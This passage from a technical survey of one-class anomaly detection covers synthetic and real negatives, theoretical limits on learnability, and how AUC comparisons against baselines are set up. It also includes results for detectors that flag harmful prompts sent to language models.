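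| Features given to the one-class SVM | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 84.2% | 82.3% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 85.2% | 81.6% | 56.9% |
| Autoencoder with splitting | 91.3% | 87.7% | 60.6% |

Schlachter and colleagues chose the decision threshold using part of the test data, which contained labelled anomalies. Someone with only normal data could not do this. The method may also raise the false alarm rate on unusual normal inputs, because it trains the network to treat them as different from typical ones.

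Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as an Algorithmist*, generate synthetic anomalies that exploit the weaknesses of a particular detector. Their method, LLM-DAS, gives a large language model a description of the detector but no data. The model writes a program to generate anomalies that should be hard to detect, and the user runs it on the training data. For an isolation forest, the program picks the normal points with the highest anomaly scores and moves them into sparser areas without much shortening their paths through the trees. A classifier then learns to separate normal data from these points, and LLM-DAS rescales the classifier's and detector's scores and adds them.

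On 36 tabular datasets, LLM-DAS raised the average AUPR of all five detectors tested:

| Detector | AUPR alone | Gain from LLM-DAS | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.598 | 0.040 | 30 |
| Isolation forest | 0.572 | 0.062 | 26 |
| One-class SVM | 0.530 | 0.072 | 25 |
| ECOD | 0.538 | 0.051 | 28 |
| DRL | 0.744 | 0.041 | 25 |

ECOD scores how extreme each feature is, and DRL is a recent neural network method. The gains are moderate, and each detector failed to improve on at least six datasets. The gains also depend on using a program written for the detector being trained. On seven datasets, a program written for the one-class SVM raised the SVM's AUPR by 0.030 on average, while one written for PCA lowered the SVM's AUPR by 0.021. Random outliers helped the isolation forest slightly but made DRL much worse.

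Real data can supply negatives too. Outlier exposure uses a large collection of unrelated inputs, such as random photographs from the internet. Deep SAD extends Deep SVDD to use a few labelled anomalies, pushing them away from the centre while it pulls normal data in. Each source of negatives involves a different assumption about future anomalies:

| Negatives | Assumption about future anomalies | An anomaly likely to get through |
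|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | They are equally likely anywhere in the box | One that differs from normal data in only a few of many features |
| Points pushed from normal data (DROCC) | They lie beyond a set distance from normal data | One closer than that distance |
| Atypical normal inputs (intra-class splitting) | They share more features with unusual normal inputs than with typical ones | A very simple image that the autoencoder rebuilds easily |
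| Unrelated real images (outlier exposure) | They look like other natural images | A normal object with a small defect |
| A few labelled anomalies (Deep SAD) | They resemble the known ones | A new type that differs in another direction |
| Generated hard cases (LLM-DAS) | They lie near normal data, where the detector is weak | One in a weak spot that the program does not cover |

### Adding noise to known anomalies

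Labelled anomalies are the most realistic negatives, but a classifier trained with no other negatives can learn a boundary that doesn't fully enclose the normal data. Lau and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to separate healthy patients from patients with high blood pressure. Nothing in its training teaches it to reject a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low.

Suppose healthy readings follow a standard Gaussian and the known anomalies follow a Gaussian centred on 4. With equal numbers of each, the classifier accepts everything below 2. It accepts even a reading of −5, where the density of healthy readings is only about 0.0000015, because that is still about a trillion times the density of the known anomalies. If uniform noise between −10 and 10 replaces half of the anomalies, the combined density of anomalies and noise is at least 0.025 throughout that range,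 which is about 17,000 times the density of healthy readings at −5. The accepted region then shrinks to roughly −2.35 to 2.01.

Noise also makes the target easier for a network to learn. If normal data and known anomalies touch but do not overlap, P(normal | x) jumps from 1 to 0 where they meet, and no continuous function can approximate the jump closely. Lau and colleagues prove that adding noise removes the jump when both densities are continuous, which provides the smoothness that the convergence rate requires.

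The experiments tested the idea on network connections, two medical datasets, product photographs and harmful text. Each training set contained normal data, at least one known type of anomaly, and as many added noise points as real ones. Adding noise improved an ordinary neural network classifier's AUPR for 19 of 24 unseen anomaly categories and 5 of 7 known ones. The table shows the results for NSL-KDD and the thyroid data, averaged over three runs.

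| Anomaly | Guessing | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (unseen) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 |
| Probe (unseen) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| Access (unseen) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Privilege (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| Hyperfunction (unseen) | 0.023 | 0.565 | 0.817 |
| Subnormal (known) | 0.053 | 0.512 | 0.751 |

The gain on denial-of-service attacks was large partly because the classifier did worse than guessing on them without noise. It also did worse than guessing on probes, and the blood pressure classifier had a similar problem at low readings. Performance on privilege attacks dropped because noise dilutes the examples of known anomalies. With 20 times as much noise, the AUPR for privilege attacks fell further, to 0.298.

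A small amount of noise gave most of the benefit. With one noise point per thousand real ones, or about 70 points, the AUPR was 0.744 for denial of service and 0.651 for probes. Seventy points cannot define the boundary of a level set in 119 dimensions. They more likely work by training the network to reject inputs that resemble neither class.

Zhou and colleagues trained a similar network on the same dataset, with noise but no real attacks. It scored much higher on denial of service (0.907 against 0.793 here) and probes (0.937 against 0.649), but much lower on privilege attacks (0.028 against 0.486) and access attacks (0.389 against 0.609). The comparison is rough because the networks are not identical, but training on labelled privilege attacks seems to have improved detection of privilege and access attacks while making the other two types harder to detect.

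The effect of noise on other methods varied:

| Method | Unseen categories improved, of 24 | Known categories improved, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 19 | 5 |
| Equality separation | 16 | 7 |
| DROCC | 19 | 5 |
| ABC | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SAD | 9 | 2 |

ABC and Deep SAD, which both build on autoencoders, had mixed results. ABC improved on all 14 unseen categories from MVTec, the product photographs, but on only four of the other ten. Noise lowered Deep SAD's AUPR from 0.899 to 0.842 on denial of service but raised it from 0.391 to 0.520 on access attacks. Deep SAD already detected denial of service well without noise, so it had less to gain there than the ordinary classifier.

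Roy, Mili and Boker (2026), in *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection*, instead try to make better use of a few real attacks. Their encoder learns from normal traffic alone, and a second stage adjusts the decision boundary using 5 to 50 examples of each of several attack types. The combination of types changes between training rounds to keep the boundary from specialising in one of them. The method assumes that whatever separates normal traffic from these attacks will also separate it from new ones.

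Tuning on a few examples of an anomaly type did not guarantee the best ranking, even for that type. On botnet traffic, Roy and colleagues report an AUC of 0.864 for their method, against 0.907 for an earlier method, ResAD. Their method had a higher F1 score (0.853 against 0.644), which depends on the chosen threshold.

### Real images as negatives

The strongest results for training against negatives come from photographs. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as normal and the other 29 as anomalies. The negatives came from a larger version of ImageNet with all the standard version's classes removed, so they included none of the test classes. An ordinary classifier trained with only 64 of these images beat the best earlier AUC of 0.857, and with the full collection it reached 0.977.

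They compared this classifier with one that has a closed accepted region in feature space. This hypersphere classifier maps an input x to features φ(x) and uses the loss

‖φ(x)‖² for normal inputs

−ln(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for negatives

The first term pulls normal inputs towards the origin, as in Deep SVDD. The second is large for a negative near the origin (4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01) and close to zero further out (0.02 at a squared distance of 4). On two-dimensional data, the closed region generalised better to new anomalies than the ordinary classifier's region. On ImageNet, the hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary classifier with very few negatives, but scored slightly lower, at 0.973, with the full collection.

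Ruff and colleagues suggest that just 64 images could represent everything that differs from a class because each photograph contains many examples of abnormality, from fine textures to whole shapes. They tested this by blurring the negatives to remove fine detail, and even slight blurring sharply reduced the AUC.

The blurring result has another possible explanation. If all the negatives are blurred, the network can separate them from normal images by sharpness alone. A network that did this would accept the test anomalies, because they are sharp. If so, the unblurred negatives worked well because they resembled the test anomalies, which were also sharp photographs of everyday objects from a closely related collection.

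Schlachter and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2018. They argued that the boundary is too loose when the reference dataset does not represent the real anomalies, and that users of one-class classifiers usually have no representative dataset. A separate CIFAR-10 experiment by Ruff and colleagues is partial evidence against this, because negatives from a single class absent from the test also worked surprisingly well. The negatives therefore do not need to show the same objects as the test anomalies, but they may still need to be the same kind of image.

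A scratched bottle is harder to detect because it looks far more like an intact bottle than like a random photograph. A classifier can separate bottles from random photographs perfectly and still accept the scratched one. Ruff and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to every kind of anomaly, and they recommend moving to harder benchmarks such as MVTec, whose anomalies are such defects.

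## When anomalies resemble normal data

A scratched bottle is a near anomaly, which means it lies close to or among normal data in the space where the detector draws its boundary. Tightening the boundary works only if the boundary is looser than the normal data require. For example, if intact bottles are 20 to 21 cm tall and the detector accepts anything up to 30 cm, a tighter boundary will catch a 25 cm bottle.

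Sometimes the features don't capture the difference between anomalies and normal data. If a detector receives only the height of each bottle, no boundary can separate scratched bottles from unscratched ones, so detecting scratches requires another measurement.

The distributions of normal and anomalous data can also overlap. Suppose cracked bottles weigh one gram less on average than intact ones, but the weight of intact bottles varies by several grams. Weight then carries some information about cracks, but many cracked bottles weigh the same as intact ones. A tighter boundary would catch more cracked bottles but would also reject more intact ones.

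Whether an anomaly is near the normal data depends on the features. Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. A white cat can have more pixels in common with a white dog than with a black cat. The white dog therefore lies among the normal data in pixel space, but it would lie well outside in features that describe whiskers and slit pupils.

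### A shift of one standard deviation

Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian and anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on 1. If we know that anomalies tend to be higher, we can use the input x itself as the score. The difference between a random anomaly and a random normal input is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5% and detects 26% of the anomalies. No detector can do better, because ranking inputs by x is the same as ranking them by the ratio of the anomaly density to the normal density.

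A one-class detector has no information about the direction of the shift. Its level set is an interval centred on zero, so its score is |x|. An anomaly y scores higher than a normal input x when y − x and y + x have the same sign. These are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.76, so the AUC is 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.64. With a threshold of 1.96, the false alarm rate is again 5%, and the detector catches 17% of the anomalies. Lowering the threshold to catch half of them would raise the false alarm rate to 29%.

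Now suppose we add 99 independent standard Gaussian measurements whose distribution is the same for normal data and anomalies. The squared distance from the centre then averages 100 for normal inputs and 101 for anomalies, with a standard deviation of about 14 in both cases.

| Measurements | Detector rejects | AUC | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high values | 0.76 | 26% |
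| 1 | large absolute values | 0.64 | 17% |
| 100 | high values of the shifted measurement | 0.76 | 26% |
| 100 | points far from the centre | 0.52 | 6% |

The one-class detector does badly because it has to detect a shift in any direction. The extra measurements do not make the anomalies any harder to distinguish for a detector that checks only the direction of the actual shift. The features include the difference between normal and anomalous data, and the boundary is not loose, because the ball around the centre is exactly the density level set.

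### Blind spots and unavoidable errors

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that even a detector with a perfect model of the normal data must make some errors if anomalies can fall where normal data have a positive density. The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition, that there is a region where normal points and anomalies both have a positive chance of landing. If all the anomalies lay exactly on one line through a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, they would meet the stated condition, but a detector could reject that line without raising false alarms, because a normal point has no chance of landing exactly on it.

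The theorem also does not give a minimum error rate, and overlap in this formal sense can be harmless. For example, unit-variance Gaussians centred on 0 and 5 overlap everywhere, yet ranking by x gives an AUC of 0.9998.

Zhang and colleagues also prove, under a mild condition, that for every score there is an anomaly distribution, different from the normal one, on which the score does no better than guessing. Their example uses a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. They create anomalies by moving each point onto the diagonal x₁ = x₂ while keeping its distance from the centre. The anomalies then have the same densities as normal data, so a density score has an AUC of 0.5. A plot of a hundred anomalies would show that they lie on a line, but the detector has to score each input separately. A score based on distance from the diagonal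 would detect all of these anomalies but fail on some other distribution. The result therefore rules out a detector that works for every kind of anomaly, but not a good detector for a kind that the user can describe.

When the distributions overlap, a wrong model can have a higher AUC than the right one. In the one-dimensional example, a detector that mistakenly puts the centre of the normal data at −1 has an AUC of 0.75 instead of 0.64, because the error moves its centre away from the anomalies. If the anomalies were centred on −1 instead, its AUC would be 0.36. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with image models. They treated one trained model as the true source of normal data and trained a second model on 40,000 images sampled from it. With photographs of celebrities as anomalies, the true model had an AUC of 0.96 and the second model 0.98. A higher AUC on one set of anomalies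 is therefore not evidence that a detector has learned the normal data better.

### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis in Fang's *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). The analysis starts with a list of possible situations, each pairing a distribution of normal data with a distribution of anomalies. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, comes as close as desired to the best available rule in every situation on the list. The amount of data it needs must not depend on which situation is true.

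If the list contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable. The Gaussian example shows why for AUC. Suppose the anomalies might be centred on 1 or on −1. The best score is x in the first case and −x in the second, with an AUC of 0.76 in both. If the anomalies are an even mixture of the two, the best score is |x|, with an AUC of 0.64. Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires the best AUC for a mixture to equal the average of the separate best AUCs. Here that average is 0.76, so the condition fails. The training data are identical in all these situations, so an algorithm cannot use them to choose between x and −x.

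For error rates, the standard is stricter still, because the algorithm must also approach the best rule for any share of anomalies in the test data. The best rule accepts almost everything when anomalies are rare but rejects far more when they are common. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) treats the share as known and points out that detection can then be learnable even when anomalies overlap with normal data.

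Ruling out overlap does not guarantee that detection can be learned either. Fang and colleagues prove that if the list contains every situation without overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little, since there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. In effect, the algorithm can accept only images it has already seen, because any other image might be an anomaly.

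Garov and Chaudhuri look for extra assumptions that make detection possible. They distinguish algorithms whose data requirements are known in advance from those that must keep collecting data until they have enough.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Amount of data known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data and anomalies do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
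| No overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not with two or more features | No |
| No overlap, and normal data have a density on a convex region | Yes | No |

When the gap τ is known, the algorithm accepts every point within τ of a training example. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, and it never accepts an anomaly if the gap exists. Its false alarm rate falls only as the balls of radius τ around the training points cover more of the normal region, which can take a huge amount of data. Ten balls of radius 0.5 can cover an interval of length 10, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 10 needs at least 4 trillion.

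Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between normal data and anomalies. That would also explain why results on far anomalies do not carry over to near ones, for which the gap is small or absent.

### Changing the coordinates

Even a perfect density estimate does not fully determine which region to accept as normal. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, propose that with unlimited data, a detector's decisions should not change under an invertible transformation of the inputs, which preserves all their information. Density level sets fail this test because such a transformation lowers the density where it stretches the space and raises it where it squeezes the space.

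Suppose the logarithm of a normal connection's duration in seconds follows a standard Gaussian. An engineer can compute the smallest region that holds 95% of normal connections using either seconds or log-seconds.

| Coordinates | Accepted durations | 0.05 seconds | 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.026 to 5.19 seconds | accept | reject |
| Log-seconds | 0.14 to 7.10 seconds | reject | accept |

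Both regions are correct level sets of the same data, but how tight each one is depends on the coordinates. Working in seconds or log-seconds amounts to assuming that anomalous durations are spread evenly on that scale.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter density rankings almost without limit. If the density is positive throughout a convex space, then for any continuous score with a positive lower bound, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. Another gives every input the same density, so density cannot rank them. The problem remains even if the overall distribution is fixed, because with two or more features, a transformation can swap a typical point and an extreme one while leaving a Gaussian distribution unchanged.

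Another example uses ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are almost black, but about one in a thousand is white. The almost black colours cover a volume of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so both have the same density. A few dark grey pixels have a lower density. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but a density threshold can reject only the dark grey ones.

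One remedy is to score inputs by the ratio of the density of normal data to a background density that describes the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The user still has to choose the background density, as when training against synthetic anomalies.

Zhang and colleagues object that no change of coordinates can move an anomaly into the normal data if the anomaly lies where the normal density is zero. They consider this the usual case for image datasets, since a collection of animals and vehicles would never include a photograph of a house number. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. That is true, but with so little noise, reversing the ranking of a house number and a typical animal would take an extreme transformation. Le Lan and Dinh's result matters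 more when a routine choice, such as whether to take logarithms, changes which inputs the detector accepts.

Ganguly and colleagues compared two anomaly scores on language model prompts, using the same features for 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Distance from the mean of the safe texts had an AUC of 0.733. The Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the features by their variation in safe text, had an AUC of 0.944. Normal data alone were enough to find the better scaling in this case, but nothing guarantees that anomalies will stand out in the directions where normal data vary little.

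### Near and far images

How different an anomaly looks to a person is a poor guide to its score. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tested a variational autoencoder trained on pictures of clothes, treating low likelihood as the sign of an anomaly. The model detected colour photographs perfectly, but its AUC on handwritten digits was 0.165, which means it usually rated a digit as more normal than clothes. Correcting the score for image complexity raised the AUC on digits to 0.932 but lowered the AUC on random noise from 1.000 to 0.490. Another correction had an AUC of at least 0.96 on all eight sets of anomalies in the comparison, so the anomalies that a detector misses need not include any that the user cares about.

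One explanation for these failures is that digits really do have a high density under the distribution of clothes pictures, but occupy so little space that samples never include them. In high dimensions, the densest point can be very unusual. With 100 standard Gaussian features, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all the data lie about 10 units away from it. Some researchers therefore reject inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density.

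Zhang and colleagues think that the models assign the wrong probabilities to the digits, and show how small the error can be. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible anomalies. If a model moves slightly more than 1% of its probability from the normal images to the anomalies, each anomaly becomes more probable than each normal image. The average negative log-likelihood of normal images rises only from 13.816 to about 13.826, and about 99% of the images the model generates are still normal. If this explanation is right, a more accurate model would solve the problem but score only slightly better on the usual tests of model quality.

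Missing features are harder to fix. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used dogs as anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUC of only 0.537. The network could tell its three classes apart without learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

They also measured each cause of failure separately in four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies, and counted its remaining errors as irreducible. That term is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better. They then used the anomalies to select the most useful directions in feature space. Using only those directions raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points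 on average, because it discarded irrelevant features like the 99 extra measurements in the Gaussian example.

Someone training a one-class classifier cannot make this selection, because it requires knowing what the anomalies will be. In one network, the directions that best revealed new kinds of object made the detector worse at detecting images of textures, plants and animals.

The best kind of detector also depends on how far the anomalies are from the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used the features of CLIP, a pretrained image and text model, to group image datasets as near, middle or far from the training images. House numbers were at a middle distance from the small CIFAR photographs but far from those in TinyImageNet. In convolutional networks, scores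 based on the margin between classes did best on near anomalies, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. In fine-tuned vision transformers, other scores did best, mainly ones based on reconstruction errors or residuals.

They also trained a simple model to recommend detectors for a new network from the geometry of its features, without using any anomalies from that network. Its recommendations cut the average shortfall from the best detector by 55–80% compared with always using the strongest single detector. Normal data can therefore help a user choose a detector, although the recommendation model learned from earlier tests that included anomalies.

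### Subtle industrial defects

A single detector's results on industrial defects can vary widely across datasets. *ABounD* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave a detector one normal image of each product and tested it on seven sets of images. The detector's training includes artificial hard cases near its decision boundary. The table compares its AUC with that of IIPAD, an earlier method, under the same conditions.

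| Images | IIPAD | ABounD |
|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| MVTec | 0.942 | 0.948 |
| BTAD | 0.896 | 0.933 |
| VisA | 0.854 | 0.873 |
| Real-IAD | 0.816 | 0.843 |
| MPDD | 0.751 | 0.828 |
| MVTec3D | 0.779 | 0.807 |

ABounD improved the average from 0.860 to 0.889, but its results differ by 0.18 between the easiest and hardest sets, so the choice of images matters much more than the choice between these two methods. The improvement can't be credited to a tighter boundary alone, because ABounD also changes the text descriptions it compares with each image.

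Small defects with little contrast remain difficult to detect. *ISP-AD* (2025) tests detectors on industrial printing defects. One of them, GLASS, reached a recall of 92.6%, so it missed about one defect in 14. *ISP-AD* attributes one detector's trouble with subtle defects partly to features from ImageNet pretraining, which may not capture fine detail in printed products. Another detector, EfficientAD, had a false alarm rate of 0.3% and located small, pronounced defects precisely, so size alone does not make a defect hard to detect.

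Irrelevant variation can also hide a defect. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec with random textures but kept the same products and defects. The performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. Locating the product before looking for defects recovered some of the loss. This step removes variation unrelated to the defect, which a tighter boundary does not do.

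### Intrusions and fraud that look ordinary

Intruders and fraudsters can deliberately imitate normal behaviour, unlike defects such as scratches. Someone using a stolen card, for example, might keep to the owner's usual shops and amounts. The overlap with normal data may grow as offenders learn what the detector accepts, so a test on past attacks can overstate how well the detector will do against future ones.

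An offender can usually imitate normal behavior only up to a point, because they still have to achieve something. A purchase may be ordinary in itself but odd for its time or place. Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, and their example is a freezing day, which is normal in Antarctica but not in the Amazon rainforest. They also describe group anomalies, in which every event looks normal but the combination does not. A detector can find the first kind only if its input includes the context, and the second only if its input includes the whole group.

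The Gaussian example shows how much grouping can help. Suppose 16 independent connections come from one computer, and all of them have the shifted distribution. The average of 16 normal connections has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a shift of 1 is four standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector that scores the average catches 98% of such groups, compared with 17% of single connections. But if only one of the 16 connections is malicious, the average moves by 0.06, and the detector catches about 6% of the groups.

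The theorem about blind spots covers only scores computed from a single input. A detector that sees many inputs from one source can also compare their distribution with the normal one. The engineer still has to guess which inputs to group together, and an offender can cause a wrong guess by spreading activity over many accounts.

### Unusual prompts to language models

Ganguly and colleagues built the detector T3 to flag harmful prompts and trained it on about 40,000 harmless ones from three public collections. Three pretrained text models turn each prompt into three feature vectors.

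T3 computes four numbers from each vector. The first two use a ball around each safe training prompt that extends to that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. One is whether the new prompt lies inside any of these balls, and the other is how many contain it. The last two use a ball around the new prompt that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the test prompts. One is whether any safe training prompts lie inside this ball, and the other is what share of them do. A one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians then learns which combinations of the resulting 12 numbers are typical of safe prompts. Under this definition, a prompt's score depends partly on which other prompts are in the test, so benchmark results could differ from results in use.

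The table gives results for the one-class SVM version. DuoGuard is a safety model that trains on labelled examples of harm.

| Source of harmful text | AUC, T3 | AUC, DuoGuard | False alarms when T3 catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.827 | 2% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.824 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.682 | 45% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.801 | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.775 | 68% |
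| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.853 | 88% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.842 | 88% |

The harmful text comes from the named benchmark, but the safe prompts come from the same collections as the training data. OffensEval consists of Twitter posts, so a detector could score very well on it just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. T3's near-perfect result therefore shows that the text is unusual, but it doesn't show whether T3 recognises offence.

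T3 did worst on BeaverTails and XSTest, where many harmful prompts are plainly worded questions. XSTest also pairs harmful requests with harmless ones in similar wording. The version of T3 with a mixture of Gaussians did better on both, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68, but fell well short of DuoGuard. A simpler Gaussian detector applied directly to text features had an AUC of 0.25 on BeaverTails, so it usually rated the harmful prompts as more typical than the safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that subtle attacks remain difficult.

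Training on more safe prompts would probably not solve this, because T3's AUC levelled off at around 0.90 on most benchmarks with about 1,000 prompts.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small classifiers on labelled harmful and harmless prompts, using the internal activations of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B as features. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 83% on BeaverTails, compared with the 67% that flagging every prompt would score if half were harmful. This result is not directly comparable with T3's AUC because both the metric and the features differ, but it suggests that a language model's features contain much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The classifier learns from the labels which direction in feature space to use, and a detector trained only on safe prompts lacks that information.

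## How AUC comparisons against baselines are set up

To compare detectors directly, researchers train and test them on the same data and compute the same measure for each, usually the AUC. Baselines are the established detectors that a new method has to beat.

### One class against the rest

Genuine anomalies are scarce, so researchers often build a test from a dataset with several labelled classes. The usual procedure has five steps:

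1. Choose one class as normal.
2. Train each detector on that class's training examples alone.
3. Score held-out examples of every class, treating all the other classes as anomalies.
4. Compute each detector's AUC from its scores.
5. Repeat with each class as the normal one and with several random seeds, then average.

The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one anomaly and one normal input, in which the anomaly gets the higher score. A tie counts as half a pair. Suppose a detector gives four normal inputs the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and three anomalies the scores 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9, which makes 12 pairs. The anomaly at 0.35 scores higher than two normal inputs, the one at 0.6 higher than three, and the one at 0.9 higher than all four. The detector orders 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

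Large test sets have millions of pairs, so programs sort the scores instead. With m anomalies and n normal inputs,

AUC = (R − m(m + 1)/2)/(mn)

where R is the sum of the anomalies' ranks, counting from the lowest score. In the example, the anomalies rank third, fifth and seventh, so R = 15 and the AUC is (15 − 6)/12 = 0.75 again.

The AUC is an average over pairs, so an AUC against nine equally large classes is the average of nine separate AUCs. A detector trained on cats could reach 0.9 against ships but only 0.5 against dogs, and the average would not show this difference.

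### The Deep SVDD comparison of 2018

Ruff and colleagues followed this procedure when they introduced Deep SVDD. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. They trained each detector on about 6,000 images of one digit or 5,000 photographs of one kind of object, then tested it on all 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-10, the test set contained 1,000 normal images and 9,000 anomalies, which form 9 million normal-anomaly pairs.

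The five baselines were a one-class SVM, kernel density estimation, an isolation forest, a convolutional autoencoder and AnoGAN. AnoGAN trains a network to generate images like the normal ones, then searches for the generated image closest to the input and uses the difference as the anomaly score. Ruff and colleagues left out LOF and similar methods because those methods have no training phase. The table gives the AUC averaged over the ten normal classes of each dataset.

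| Detector | How Ruff and colleagues chose the settings | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | Kernel width by AUC on 10% of the labelled test images; better of two values of ν | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| Kernel density estimation | Kernel width by likelihood of held-out normal images | 0.869 | 0.649 |
| Isolation forest | Recommended values | 0.923 | 0.555 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | Same encoder design as Deep SVDD | 0.897 | 0.594 |
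| AnoGAN | Values from earlier papers | 0.913 | 0.618 |
| Deep SVDD, soft boundary | Better of two values of ν | 0.935 | 0.633 |
| Deep SVDD, one-class | Fixed network and training schedule | 0.948 | 0.648 |

The one-class version of Deep SVDD was best or joint best on nine of the ten digits. On CIFAR-10 its average was no higher than those of two much older methods, and the best detector changed from class to class:

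| Normal class | One-class SVM | Kernel density | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | AnoGAN | Deep SVDD, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.616 | 0.612 | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| Automobile | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.508 | 0.574 | 0.547 | 0.659 |
| Bird | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.492 | 0.489 | 0.529 | 0.508 |
| Cat | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.591 |
| Deer | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.498 | 0.540 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
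| Dog | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.603 | 0.657 |
| Frog | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.429 | 0.512 | 0.585 | 0.677 |
| Horse | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.551 | 0.586 | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| Ship | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| Truck | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.589 | 0.673 | 0.665 | 0.731 |

Kernel density estimation did best on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues suggest that these images share a simple overall structure. For example, most truck photographs divide into street and sky, and frog photographs have similar colours. A detector can therefore do fairly well on them without recognising the object.

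The random seed also affected the comparison. On aeroplanes, Deep SVDD's AUC averaged only 0.001 above the one-class SVM's but had a standard deviation of 0.041 between seeds, so a single run could easily have put either method well ahead.

The tuning favoured the one-class SVM. Ruff and colleagues tried ten kernel widths and kept the one that best separated normal images from labelled anomalies in a sample of the test set, which they acknowledge gave it "a small supervised advantage". Kernel density estimation did not have this advantage but matched the one-class SVM on CIFAR-10, so the labels probably helped little there. The labels may explain part of the SVM's lead on MNIST.

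The deep methods had an advantage because their convolutional layers are designed for images, whereas the one-class SVM, kernel density estimation and the isolation forest received pixels compressed with PCA. The comparison with the autoencoder is easier to interpret, because Deep SVDD starts from the autoencoder's trained encoder. Training that encoder further to pull its outputs towards a centre, and using distance from the centre as the anomaly score, raised the average AUC from 0.897 to 0.948 on MNIST and from 0.594 to 0.648 on CIFAR-10.

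Ruff and colleagues also tested the detectors on stop signs that an attacker had subtly altered to fool a classifier. Deep SVDD had an AUC of 0.803, the autoencoder 0.791 and the one-class SVM 0.675. But the test set had only 20 altered signs and 270 normal ones, so moving one altered sign from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by 0.05, about four times the gap between Deep SVDD and the autoencoder.

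### Results copied from earlier papers

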